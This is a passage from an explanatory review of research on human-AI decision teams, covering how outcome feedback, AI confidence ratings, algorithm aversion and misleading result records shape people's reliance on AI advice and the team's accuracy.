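Among the AIs with 66% accuracy, teams scored 11 points higher with the one whose confidence was most informative than with the one whose confidence was least informative. The AI in the bottom row had the lowest overall accuracy, no higher than the participants' own, but teams using it scored 23 points higher than it would have alone. People also did better with it than with the three more accurate AIs whose confidence was less informative.

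Participants came within about 4 points of the formula's prediction in every group, so they must have made good use of the confidence ratings. They saw the correct answer after each of the 100 animations, so they could learn what the ratings meant. Li and Steyvers gave everyone this feedback, so their results don't show how well people would have done without it.

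## Does showing the right answer after each decision make the team more accurate?

Researchers have tested outcome feedback by comparing people who see the right answer after each decision with people who don't. The feedback usually changed how much people relied on the AI, but its effect on accuracy ranged from a modest gain to a clear loss.

### What can people learn from a right answer?

Suppose a person judges that a hotel review is genuine, the AI calls it fake, and the screen then shows that it was fake. The person learns something about fake reviews, about their own accuracy, and about the AI's accuracy. If the team later becomes more accurate, any of these three lessons could be the reason.

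In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) write that people can learn from an AI, which improves the decisions they make alone, and learn about it, which improves the weight they give its advice. They asked 288 people to predict house prices with the help of different AIs. People who had worked with an AI whose rules they could see made better predictions on their own afterward, especially if the rules were simple. But black-box AIs and those with more complex visible rules did more to stop people from wrongly discounting the advice.

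The best design therefore depended on the person's ability. People with low ability gained most from visible rules of moderate complexity, which helped with both kinds of learning. People with high ability did best with a black box, because they had less to learn about house prices and were more likely to dismiss good advice.

Recording people's first answers, as the judge-advisor system does, lets an experimenter separate better judgment from better use of advice. On a yes/no question, the team's accuracy is the accuracy of these first answers, plus the share of cases where the person corrects a mistake after seeing the advice, minus the share where they abandon a right answer. A hypothetical example shows why this matters:

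| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that are right | 60% | 66% |
| Mistakes corrected after advice | 12% | 10% |
| Right answers abandoned after advice | 4% | 3% |
| Final answers that are right | 68% | 73% |

Feedback raises the team's accuracy by 5 points here, but the person's own judgment improves by 6 points. The AI's advice now adds 7 points instead of 8, partly because the person makes fewer mistakes for it to correct. Someone who looked only at the final answers might wrongly conclude that people had learned to use the AI better.

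What people learn about their own accuracy is harder to separate from what they learn about the AI's, because on a yes/no question, telling someone whether the AI was right also tells them whether they were. A researcher would need to show some people their own results on cases they judged alone, and show others the AI's results on cases they never judged. Showing only the percentage correct, without the individual answers, would keep participants from also learning the task. The experiments that varied whether people received feedback did not separate the two in this way.

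In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They saw the right answer after each of 100 cells, practiced with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then judged 120 cells with neither feedback nor AI. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, from just under 70%. Because they had no help in the last phase, this gain must reflect better judgment of the cells. But everyone had received both feedback and AI predictions, so either could have caused it.

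These novices did not learn how confident to be from seeing the right answers. During training, almost half of their probability estimates were 10% or lower or 90% or higher, far more extreme than their accuracy justified. In the final test, two of the three groups were as overconfident as before. The third group's calibration error fell by about a third after it practiced with an AI that expressed less confidence than its accuracy justified. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* also cites earlier research in which outcome feedback did not improve the calibration of probability judgments.

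Showing people the right answer after each decision may help a team less if they remain overconfident. In an experiment reported in *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, people with accurate beliefs about their own ability gained more from AI assistance than others of equal ability. The people who gained most had low ability and knew it. If seeing the right answers doesn't correct overconfidence, people may also need to see their score.

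Showing people the right answer can also be a slow way to teach them the task. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who received minimal feedback after their decisions scored 0.14 on a measure of learning, compared with 0.34 for those who saw an AI's explanation instead and 0.32 for those whose feedback included an explanation. The experiment had 221 participants, and a replication with 270 gave the same pattern.

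### When feedback makes predictions too bold

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that showing people the actual outcome after each case made them less accurate. Online participants estimated, in steps of 10%, the probability that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date (1,156 people), or that a borrower would default on a loan (732 people). Each participant judged 40 real cases and was randomly assigned to work alone or to see an algorithm's estimate in one of several formats. One of the groups that saw the estimate also learned the actual outcome after each case.

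Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the person defaulted or broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75. Participants' bonuses depended on this score.

| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Person with the algorithm's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
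| The same, plus outcome feedback | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Person guesses first, then sees the estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Outcome feedback eliminated almost all of the benefit of having the algorithm in the pretrial task and about half of it in the loan task. The differences are small, at less than a tenth of the standard deviation of scores across predictions, but they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

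Participants changed their approach as soon as they saw the first outcome. In the pretrial task, 43% of the feedback group's first predictions matched the algorithm's estimate, but an average of 26% matched on the other 39 cases. Many people had switched to predicting 0% or 100%. Predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common in the pretrial task and 2.8 times as common in the loan task. Participants seem to have concluded that their predictions should be as definite as the outcomes, since each defendant or borrower either did what the algorithm warned of or did not.

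If a borrower has a 30% chance of defaulting, a prediction of 30% scores 0.79 on average and a prediction of 0% scores 0.70. But the prediction of 0% is exactly right for 70% of such borrowers, so a person who checks each prediction against the result may think 0% is the better prediction.

This kind of harm matters less when people only have to choose between two actions. If a bank refuses loans when the risk of default is above 50%, someone who rounds 30% down to 0% will still approve the loan. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about people who report probabilities than about people who make yes/no decisions.

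Participants who got feedback also didn't seem to learn how accurate they or the algorithm were. At the end of the study, all participants rated the algorithm's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions. In the feedback group, people's confidence had no detectable relationship with how well they had done, and their ratings of the algorithm had no detectable relationship with how well it had done on their 40 cases. But the algorithm was the same for everyone, and its score differed between participants only because they saw different cases, so a participant who ignored that variation wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

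The feedback group also treated Black and white defendants more differently. On average, the group's predictions were 1.3 percentage points higher than the algorithm's estimates for Black defendants and 2.8 points lower for white defendants. This gap was 4.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for people who saw the algorithm's estimates but not the outcomes.

People who guessed first and then saw the algorithm's estimate were the most accurate in both tasks, though they never learned any outcomes. Even their first guesses scored 0.772 in the pretrial task and 0.799 in the loan task, about the same as the final predictions of people who saw the estimate from the start. Green and Chen conclude that these participants learned the task from the algorithm. An estimate of 30% may teach someone more about a type of borrower than learning that one such borrower repaid.

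### A gain that depends on how accuracy is measured

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) reached a more favorable conclusion about feedback in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, which later appeared at a conference as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024). In two experiments, 800 and 711 online participants estimated the probability that a couple who had met through speed dating would want a second date.

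Participants first judged 12 couples alone, then went through them again with an AI's prediction for each and could revise their own. The AI was about 79% accurate. The first two couples were practice, so the analysis covered the other ten. Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned people to see or not see the outcome after each revised prediction. Within each group, people got either no explanation, a chart of the factors that most influenced the AI's predictions in general, or a chart of the factors that influenced its prediction for that particular couple.

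To measure reliance, which they call behavioral trust, the researchers used the weight of advice:

(initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI's prediction).

The weight a person gives the AI's prediction is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. Outcome feedback raised this weight by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The effects of the two kinds of explanation were at most about half as large, and only one of the four effects (two in each experiment) was statistically significant.

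The improvement in accuracy was smaller. Ahn and colleagues measured absolute error, the distance between a prediction and the outcome (0 or 1). Seeing the AI's predictions reduced this error by 14.6% to 17.0% in the groups without feedback and by 18.5% to 22.1% in the groups with feedback. After adjusting for how hard each couple was to predict, feedback improved accuracy by 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by 0.05 in the second, where the improvement could easily be due to chance. Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy.

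Even the gain in the first experiment may not mean that people made better predictions, because people can lower their absolute error just by making more extreme predictions. Suppose a couple has a 30% chance of wanting a second date. Someone who predicts 30% will have an average absolute error of 0.42. Rounding down to 0% lowers that to 0.30, even though the person has learned nothing about the couple. The same change raises the average squared error, the measure Green and Chen used, from 0.21 to 0.30.

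Ahn and colleagues report that feedback led people to make more extreme predictions. When they repeated the analysis with squared error, the effect of feedback was close to zero across the two experiments (*p* = .92). Squared error also determined participants' bonuses, so there is no sign that feedback earned them more money. The loss reported by Green and Chen and the gain reported by Ahn and colleagues may both come largely from people treating a yes/no outcome as a reason to predict 0% or 100%.

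Ahn and colleagues originally planned to measure how well each person's predictions ranked the couples who wanted a second date above those who didn't. On this measure, feedback helped in the first experiment, but scores were slightly lower with feedback in the second. The two experiments combined show no detectable effect (*p* = .61). The researchers used absolute error instead because ten couples were too few to produce a stable ranking for each person. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for better accuracy depends on a measure that people can improve by making bolder predictions.

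People's bold predictions can also inflate the measure of reliance. Someone who starts at 50%, sees the AI's prediction of 69% and moves to 100% gets a weight of 2.6, although a person who fully trusted the AI would have stopped at 69%. Ahn and colleagues found that some people with feedback overshot the AI, while others moved away from its prediction, which lowers the average weight. This makes it hard to tell how much of the increase in weight came from people believing the AI more.

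The two experiments also displayed the outcome differently. The first showed a table with the person's prediction, the AI's prediction and the score each had earned on that couple. The second showed only a sentence saying what the couple had done. Accuracy improved more in the first experiment, as expected if people benefit from comparing themselves with the AI. But the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance, or to the experiments recruiting participants from different websites.

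An exploratory analysis suggests that people who received feedback tended to rely on the AI more over time. But when following the AI had made their prediction about a couple worse, they then relied on it less, and their next prediction tended to be less accurate. People without feedback showed no such drop in reliance, since they couldn't know that the advice had made their prediction worse.

### Learning which AI to believe

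Two-option questions avoid the problem of bold predictions, because people can't improve or worsen their answers by rounding them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave psychology undergraduates 30 such questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. The students answered alone, then received advice from a language model on five of the questions. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for.

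The experiment that tested feedback most directly had 420 students. One version of the model argued for the right answer on each of the first four questions, and another argued for the wrong one. The researchers randomly split the students into a group that learned the correct answer after each question and a group that did not. The fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and both versions argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students the model persuaded in conversation.

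| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students learned to believe the model that had been right and to doubt the one that had been wrong. Without feedback, the model that had been wrong four times in a row was at least as persuasive as the one that had been right (the 10-point difference between them could be chance).

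On average, though, feedback did not make students more accurate on the last question. They all started with the right answer, so everyone the model persuaded ended up wrong. With the two versions weighted equally, the model persuaded 44% of students with feedback and 43% without. Feedback made students less likely to accept a wrong answer from the model with the bad record, but more likely to accept one from the model with the good record.

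This result depends on the study's design, because the model had never been wrong until the researchers measured its influence, and then it began to mislead people. In ordinary work, an AI with a good record will usually go on being right, so trusting it more should make the team more accurate.

Two earlier experiments by Jones and colleagues give a better idea of what happens when the AI's quality stays the same. In one, 123 students received feedback. When the helpful model disagreed with them, 80% switched to its correct answer on the first question and 95% on the fourth. The share who switched to the unhelpful model's wrong answer fell from 56% to 35%. Both changes mean more correct answers. In the other experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and their reliance on the AI did not change systematically across the questions. Each percentage comes from only about 20 people, and the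 researchers ran the two experiments at different times.

People can suspect that an AI is often wrong and still find its next argument convincing. Students without feedback had some sense that the unhelpful model was wrong more often, rating it 4.0 on a seven-point scale for how often it had been wrong, compared with 3.0 for the helpful one. But on the last question, which in this experiment was one they felt unsure about, 89% followed the unhelpful model and 90% followed the helpful one.

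Most AIs are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which makes their records harder to learn from. The experiment with 123 students also included a model that had been right on two of the first four questions. It persuaded 80% of students on the last question, compared with 95% for the model with a perfect record and 61% for the one that had always been wrong. The researchers couldn't confidently distinguish the 80% from either of the other figures. Four results are enough to identify an AI that is always wrong, but the earlier calculations showed that it can take hundreds to tell 60% accuracy from 70%.

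The main experiment also tested whether people needed a conversation to learn how far to believe a source. Some students saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, the message persuaded 25% of them if its source had been right before and 6% if the source had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversations were much more persuasive overall (42% against 17%), but students also learned from feedback how far to believe a source that gave no reasons.

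### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who never see the right answer may look for other evidence of their accuracy, such as whether the AI agrees with them. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 493 online workers, who predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. Each worker made a prediction, saw an AI's, and could then revise their own.

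Participants first judged 15 cases, including ten hard ones on which two equally accurate models gave opposite predictions. The researchers switched between the models so that the AI agreed with a participant on one, five or nine of these ten cases. In half of the conditions, participants saw the actual outcome after each of the 15 cases. All participants then judged another 15 cases without seeing any outcomes.

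Without feedback, people became more confident in their own predictive ability when the AI had agreed with them more often. On a five-point scale, people the AI had matched on five hard cases rated their confidence 0.38 points higher than those it had matched on one. Those it had matched on nine rated theirs another 0.17 points higher, but that difference could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues detected no effect of agreement on confidence among people who received feedback, but they don't report directly testing whether the effect differed between people with and without feedback.

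Agreement between two judges is reasonable evidence of accuracy when they reach their answers independently, as triangulation assumes. In this study it was almost no evidence, because the researchers had chosen the AI's answers to produce agreement. Participants without feedback had no way to discover this, whereas feedback let the others judge their own accuracy by the outcomes.

Feedback also reduced reliance on the AI. Among people whose answers agreed least with the AI's in the first phase, final answers in the second phase matched the AI's in 66% of cases with feedback and 76% without. Fogliato and colleagues do not report whether this changed the accuracy of the final answers. Relying on the AI less may have been appropriate, because people had seen it get only about half of the hard cases right in the first phase.

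The effect of feedback on reliance therefore depends on the record people see. Reliance rose in the speed-dating task, where the AI was usually better than the participants, and fell in the rearrest task. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it rose or fell depending on whether the model had been helpful.

### Do studies with feedback find more synergy?

The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues (revised August 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Ten of the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis gave outcome feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons between a team and the better of its two members. None of the ten varied whether participants received feedback, so Berger and colleagues had to compare different studies.

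| Studies | Comparisons | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With AI explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With AI explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

If scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a Hedges' *g* of −0.17 would mean the team scored 1.7 points below its better member, and 0.12 would mean it scored 1.2 points above. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions. The interval for all studies with feedback runs from a moderate loss to a moderate gain, so these studies don't show that teams with feedback outperform their better member.

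Berger and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor of 2.4 for the difference between studies with and without feedback. This means the data are 2.4 times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. Someone who first thought a difference was as likely as not should now be about 70% sure that there is one. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

The evidence is stronger for studies that gave people explanations of the AI's recommendations. In these studies, the difference associated with feedback was 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), with a Bayes factor of 21, which would make someone who started at even odds about 95% sure that there is a difference. The data also strongly support negative synergy when people had explanations without feedback (a Bayes factor of 17), but only moderately support positive synergy when they had both (4.0). In studies without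 explanations, the Bayes factor was 0.59, which is slight evidence against feedback making any difference.

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. Someone who repeatedly sees persuasive explanations for recommendations that turn out to be wrong can learn to discount that kind of explanation. Without feedback, a persuasive explanation may make a wrong recommendation easier to accept.

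However, only four of the ten studies with feedback also gave explanations, so the figure of 0.30 is based on very few tasks. In the reanalysis's list, 36 of the 98 comparisons with feedback came from a single 2021 study by Bansal and others, in which people classified beer and Amazon reviews and answered law school admission questions. Comparisons from one study provide less independent evidence than the same number from many studies. The statistical model accounts for this, which is one reason the intervals are so wide.

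The result is also correlational, so studies with feedback may have differed from the others in ways that made synergy easier to achieve. In the original meta-analysis, synergy was 1.00 higher when the person was the better member of the team than when the AI was. If the person was better in, say, 60% of comparisons with feedback but only 30% of those without, this alone would produce a difference of 0.30, almost as large as the one Berger and colleagues found.

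They tried to rule out such explanations by adding each study characteristic from the original meta-analysis to the model alongside feedback. The effects kept the same direction in all 12 models. So no single one of these characteristics is likely to explain the whole pattern, but several together could, as could something nobody recorded.

Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned both feedback and explanations, so their experiments can check the most striking part of the reanalysis. If explanations needed feedback to be useful, the combination should have improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Neither experiment showed a reliable sign of this. Random assignment gives better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between studies, but the experiments tested only one kind of explanation, a bar chart of important factors, and people had only ten scored couples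 to learn how to use it.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced the reanalysis in October 2026 in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, which calls the earlier verdict on human-AI teams "overly pessimistic". The lack of research on feedback supports some caution about that verdict. Berger and colleagues cite a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decisions, only six of which provided outcome feedback.

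Averages over a whole experiment can also hide learning. A person who scores 60% in the first half and 80% in the second has the same average as someone who scores 70% throughout, but will probably make better decisions from then on. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. Berger and colleagues separately analyzed three studies with data on individual decisions and found that people gradually moved toward the better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from, but not when those signals were missing.

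## When do the results people see mislead them?

The outcome of a decision doesn't always reflect how good the decision was. Someone who judges an AI by a few recent results may therefore stop using one that makes better decisions than they do, even though every result they saw was accurate.

In the earlier bread shop example with the wide range of demand (50 to 950 loaves), a missed sale costs $3 and an unsold loaf costs $1. Suppose the AI recommends the best order, 725 loaves, and the manager prefers 500.

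| Demand | Share of days | Profit from the AI's order, compared with the manager's |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | 50% | $225 less |
| 500 to 725 | 25% | between $225 less and $675 more |
| Above 725 | 25% | $675 more |

The AI's order earns $112.50 more per day on average, but the manager's order earns more on 56% of days. If the manager counts the days on which each order would have done better, their own will be ahead 62% of the time after five days and about 69% of the time after 30, so more experience makes this manager more confident in the worse order. A running total of profits is the better guide here. By that measure, the manager's order will be ahead 30% of the time after five days and only about 6% of the time after 30.

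On yes/no questions, results mislead people mainly when they look at too few at once. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 70% of the time, the person will still score higher in about a quarter of all sets of five decisions. Someone who compares scores on each set of five, and stops using the AI the first time it scores lower, has an 82% chance of dropping it within 30 decisions, compared with about 17% for someone who waits to compare scores on all 30.

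### Kind and wicked feedback

Seeing more results can correct for bad luck, but not for results that are consistently misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate, plentiful and directly linked to the judgments behind it, and "wicked" if its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early 20th-century New York physician who became known for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He infected patients by feeling their tongues with his hands, so his predictions of typhoid always came true.

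Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases people learn from with the cases where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the two differ only by chance, even if it is so noisy that nobody can predict well, and wicked if they differ systematically. The examples in the middle column below come from their account of a manager who uses a test to choose job candidates, and the right-hand column applies the same problems to an AI's score.

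| Problem | Hiring example | A similar problem with an AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Some results are missing | The manager never sees how rejected candidates would have performed | A bank learns whether borrowers repay only if it lends to them |
| The cases have changed | Strong candidates stop applying, and the manager doesn't notice | A hospital installs a new scanner, but the score comes from images taken on the old one |
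| The decision affects the result | New employees do well because they get excellent mentors | Borrowers the AI rates as risky pay higher interest, which makes them more likely to default |

Sales figures alone can mislead the bread shop's manager. If the manager orders 500 loaves and sells them all, demand was at least 500, but the manager can't tell whether it was 510 or 900. When demand is below 500, the leftover loaves show that the AI's order of 725 would have wasted another 225. The manager can therefore compare the two orders exactly only on days when the AI's order would have been worse, so a hundred days of these results would mislead the manager more than five days would.

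People can also get a misleading picture of an AI's accuracy by giving up on it too soon. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad experience and so never find out that it was better than it seemed. An AI that is right 70% of the time will be wrong on at least two of its first three cases for about 22% of users. If the AI gives advice only on request, a user who stops asking will see no further evidence of its accuracy. A display that keeps scoring the AI's recommendations, whether or not anyone follows them, can correct a bad first impression.

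### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Even with prompt and complete feedback, people may draw stronger conclusions from an algorithm's mistakes than from a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, people used application data to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how real MBA students had ranked on a measure of success. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

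The researchers randomly assigned the 361 participants in Study 1 to four groups. One group made predictions about 15 students and saw the right answer after each. Another saw the model's predictions and the right answers. A third made their own predictions and saw both the model's predictions and the right answers. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 points of the right answer.

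Using the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions, yet people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in Studies 3a and 3b, where 1,446 online participants predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and for 610 of them (83%) the model had the smaller average error. In three of the four studies with a comparison group, even these participants were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The exception was Study 3a (*p* = .11).

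Judging from the reported test statistics, seeing both sets of predictions reduced the share of people choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points in Study 1, but by only about 13 and 15 points in the airline studies. The drop may have been smaller in the airline studies because the model had a much larger lead, though the participants and payments also differed. In Study 1, the drop was about 33 points among people who saw the model win, so it must have been larger among those who saw it lose. People responded to the comparison, but not enough to offset the effect of seeing the model make mistakes.

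In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. Again, those who had seen the model's results chose it less often, so attachment to one's own judgment can't explain that result.

The lower opinion of the model partly corrected an overestimate. In Study 1, the control group guessed that the model would come within 5 points of the truth 47% of the time and that they would do so 37% of the time. The true figures were about 18% and 14%. People who had seen both sets of results gave lower and more accurate estimates, 37% for the model and 32% for themselves. Although they still expected the model to do better, they were about equally confident in the model and themselves, rating each about 2.6 or 2.7 on a five-point scale. The control group rated the model 3.0 and themselves 2.7. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and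 the person chose the person.

This resembles the earlier example of someone who overrates both themselves and the AI and makes worse decisions after correcting only one of those beliefs. However, participants in Study 1 answered these questions after making their choice and may have adjusted their answers to justify it, which weakens the evidence.

### When nobody can predict well

Whether people see the model outperform them also depends on how they measure accuracy. In Study 1, 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model make the smaller average error. If they had instead counted predictions within 5 points of the truth, a rough calculation suggests that only about half of the 90 would have seen the model ahead. Over 15 students, the model would typically make about 2.7 predictions that close, and the participant about 2.1.

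People seem to care more about being nearly right than about keeping their average error low. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and found "diminishing sensitivity" to error, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one off by 2 feels larger than the difference between one off by 10 and one off by 12.

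Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 4, while a person's are perfect half the time and off by 9 the other half. The algorithm has the smaller average error, 4 compared with 4.5. But if a user's disappointment equals the square root of the error, it will average 2 with the algorithm and 1.5 with the person. The user will prefer the person, even after seeing an accurate record of both.

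This preference matters most when outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best algorithm is then rarely close to perfect. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes an experiment in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As the researchers made outcomes less predictable, more people chose their own forecasts, including people who recognized that the algorithm was better on average. They thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that waiting for better technology won't solve this problem, because no algorithm can remove the uncertainty in the outcome.

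A further 16 studies suggest that the preference also affects which predictions people make. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with 5 the most common and an average of 3.2. An algorithm designed to minimize squared error would predict 3.2 every time and never be exactly right. A person who always predicted 5 would be exactly right as often as possible, but would have a larger squared error. Participants in these studies tended to predict the most likely outcome, and preferred models that did the same. A display that counted exact hits would favor the person who always predicted 5, and one that averaged squared errors would favor the algorithm. Designers need to choose the measure that matches the real consequences of mistakes, and tell people why it matters.

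However, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a representative survey, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in the number of errors people would accept from algorithms. But accepting errors in a survey is a different task from choosing a forecaster. In the bread shop, people followed the AI more often when demand was less predictable, although they trusted it less.

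### Do people forgive an AI less than a person?

If people judge an AI's mistakes more harshly than a person's, their reading of side-by-side feedback will be biased against the AI even when both scores are accurate. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, found no such penalty in an experiment with 900 online participants. Each participant saw 24 records of eight results, each a success or a failure, and decided after each record whether to count on the next result being a success. Everyone saw the same records, but some were told they came from an AI predicting stock prices, others from a human doing the same, and the rest from dice.

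People were 56 percentage points more likely to count on the AI after a record of mostly successes than after the same record with every success and failure swapped. The difference was 61 points for the human forecaster and 30 for the dice. A simple test found no clear difference between reactions to the AI and to the human. In a more detailed model, people reacted slightly more strongly to the human's record, and after mostly failures they were a little less likely to count on the human than on the AI, which is the opposite of an extra penalty for AI.

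The experiment also shows how strongly people can react to luck. In the researchers' data, many of the eight-result records had sometimes come before a success and sometimes before a failure. The researchers could therefore randomly assign people to a version in which the most common answers usually turned out right or usually turned out wrong. In the AI group, people got about 16 of 24 right in the favorable version and 8 in the unfavorable one. They then learned their score and chose an AI or a human as the source for one last round.

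The researchers assigned good and bad scores at random, but people still left both AI and human sources more often after a bad score. In the AI group, 65% stayed with AI after a good score and 47% after a bad one. In the group that had seen human forecasts, 25% stayed with a human after a good score and 12% after a bad one. The two drops, 18 and 13 points, were not significantly different.

These results don't directly contradict Dietvorst and colleagues. Herold and colleagues showed participants simple successes and failures, while participants in the earlier studies saw the size of each error and often compared the model with themselves. Expectations may also have changed since 2015. In Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3b, people who had seen no predictions thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about 6 right. Almost any record would have disappointed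 them, while people who start with more realistic expectations have less reason to lose confidence.

The speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues are consistent with this, since people relied on the AI more after seeing its score, even though the score reflected its mistakes. There is less evidence on whether people who do penalize an AI for its mistakes stop doing so with longer experience. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people only 10 or 15 predictions before the choice. Berger and colleagues found that people gradually shifted toward better-performing AIs, which suggests that some early aversion may fade when feedback is informative.

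### Blaming the wrong adviser

A single result at the end of a long task can be accurate without showing which decision caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game and analyzed the choices of 26 video game players. Each player had five aircraft to divide between protecting their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI recommended how many to use for defense and another how many to use for offense, and the player decided. Each person played six games and saw a final score after each one.

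The timing of the defense mattered most. Players did best by sending defenders late and a few at a time, but the defense AI tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. Attack timing mattered less, but after a bad score, players who had attacked early, as the offense AI recommended, often attacked later in the next game and left their defense unchanged. They did this much less often after a good score (*p* = .002).

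Parakh and Feigh conclude from the players' moves that players blamed the wrong adviser, but they did not analyze the questionnaires in which players rated their trust in each AI. A player might have correctly blamed the defense but chosen a poor remedy, holding back attackers to strengthen it. The experiment also had no group that received immediate feedback on each decision, and everyone could watch a running score during the game. It therefore shows that people can change the wrong thing after a bad result, but not that the delay caused them to.

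The final scores were a poor guide to how good the advisers were in other ways. The researchers used poorly trained AIs in the easiest games and fully trained ones in the harder games, so players tended to get their best scores with the worst advisers. The final screen also displayed every negative score as zero, so a narrow loss looked the same as a heavy one. Someone who chose between the AIs by comparing final scores might well have kept the worse ones.

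Parakh and Feigh recommend showing how much each decision contributed to the result. That would be hard in this game because both advisers drew on the same five aircraft, so a weak defense could result from sending too many on offense. It is easier when each case has its own right answer, as with mammograms, because a display can then score each adviser's recommendation separately.

### When people chase the number on the screen

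Even an accurate measure can worsen performance if people focus on it at the expense of something more important. Carnegie Mellon University's *In Study, Real-Time Feedback on Metrics of Collaborative Processes Failed to Boost Performance* (2026) describes two experiments in which teams of four worked on an online search-and-rescue task. In one, some teams saw live measures of their effort, use of members' skills and coordination strategy. These teams changed their behavior but performed no better than teams without the display.

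In the other experiment, the researchers displayed only effort, the measure that earlier research had linked most strongly to performance. Teams paid more attention to effort and less to coordination, and performed worse than teams that saw no feedback. A measure can correlate with good performance without being a good target. For example, teams that coordinate well may also work hard, but a team won't learn to coordinate by working harder.

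These teams had no AI adviser, and the displays measured how people worked rather than how often they were right. The results therefore don't show that accuracy scores for a person and an AI would fail. A person who concentrates on accuracy risks neglecting less than one who concentrates on effort, because accuracy is usually the goal itself and effort is only a means to finding more victims.

The risk is greater if a display shows only part of what matters. A radiologist who sees only the share of cancers found could raise it by calling more healthy patients back for tests. A display of how often a person accepts the AI's recommendations would be even more like the effort measure, because the person could raise it to 100% by accepting every recommendation, right or wrong.

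The timing of feedback may also matter. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon suggest that teams would gain more from well-timed chances to reflect than from continuous feedback while they work. The dot task did something similar by showing scores only during breaks. This also made each score less dependent on luck than the last few results would have been.

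## Why do people who have seen the scores still prefer their own judgment?

People sometimes reject a more accurate adviser even when the results they have seen aren't misleading. In the soldier experiments, most students chose their own answers after learning that the detector had made far fewer errors. People who do this may overrate themselves, want to improve, enjoy the task, or feel that relying on a machine reflects badly on them.

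### Trying to beat a simple rule

In *Factors Influencing the Use of a Decision Rule in a Probabilistic Task* (1986), Arkes, Dawes and Christensen showed participants three grades for each of 20 students and asked them to judge whether each student had won honors. Participants also had a rule simple enough to apply themselves, which was to answer "honors" for anyone with two or more A's and "no honors" for everyone else. The rule was right 70% of the time.

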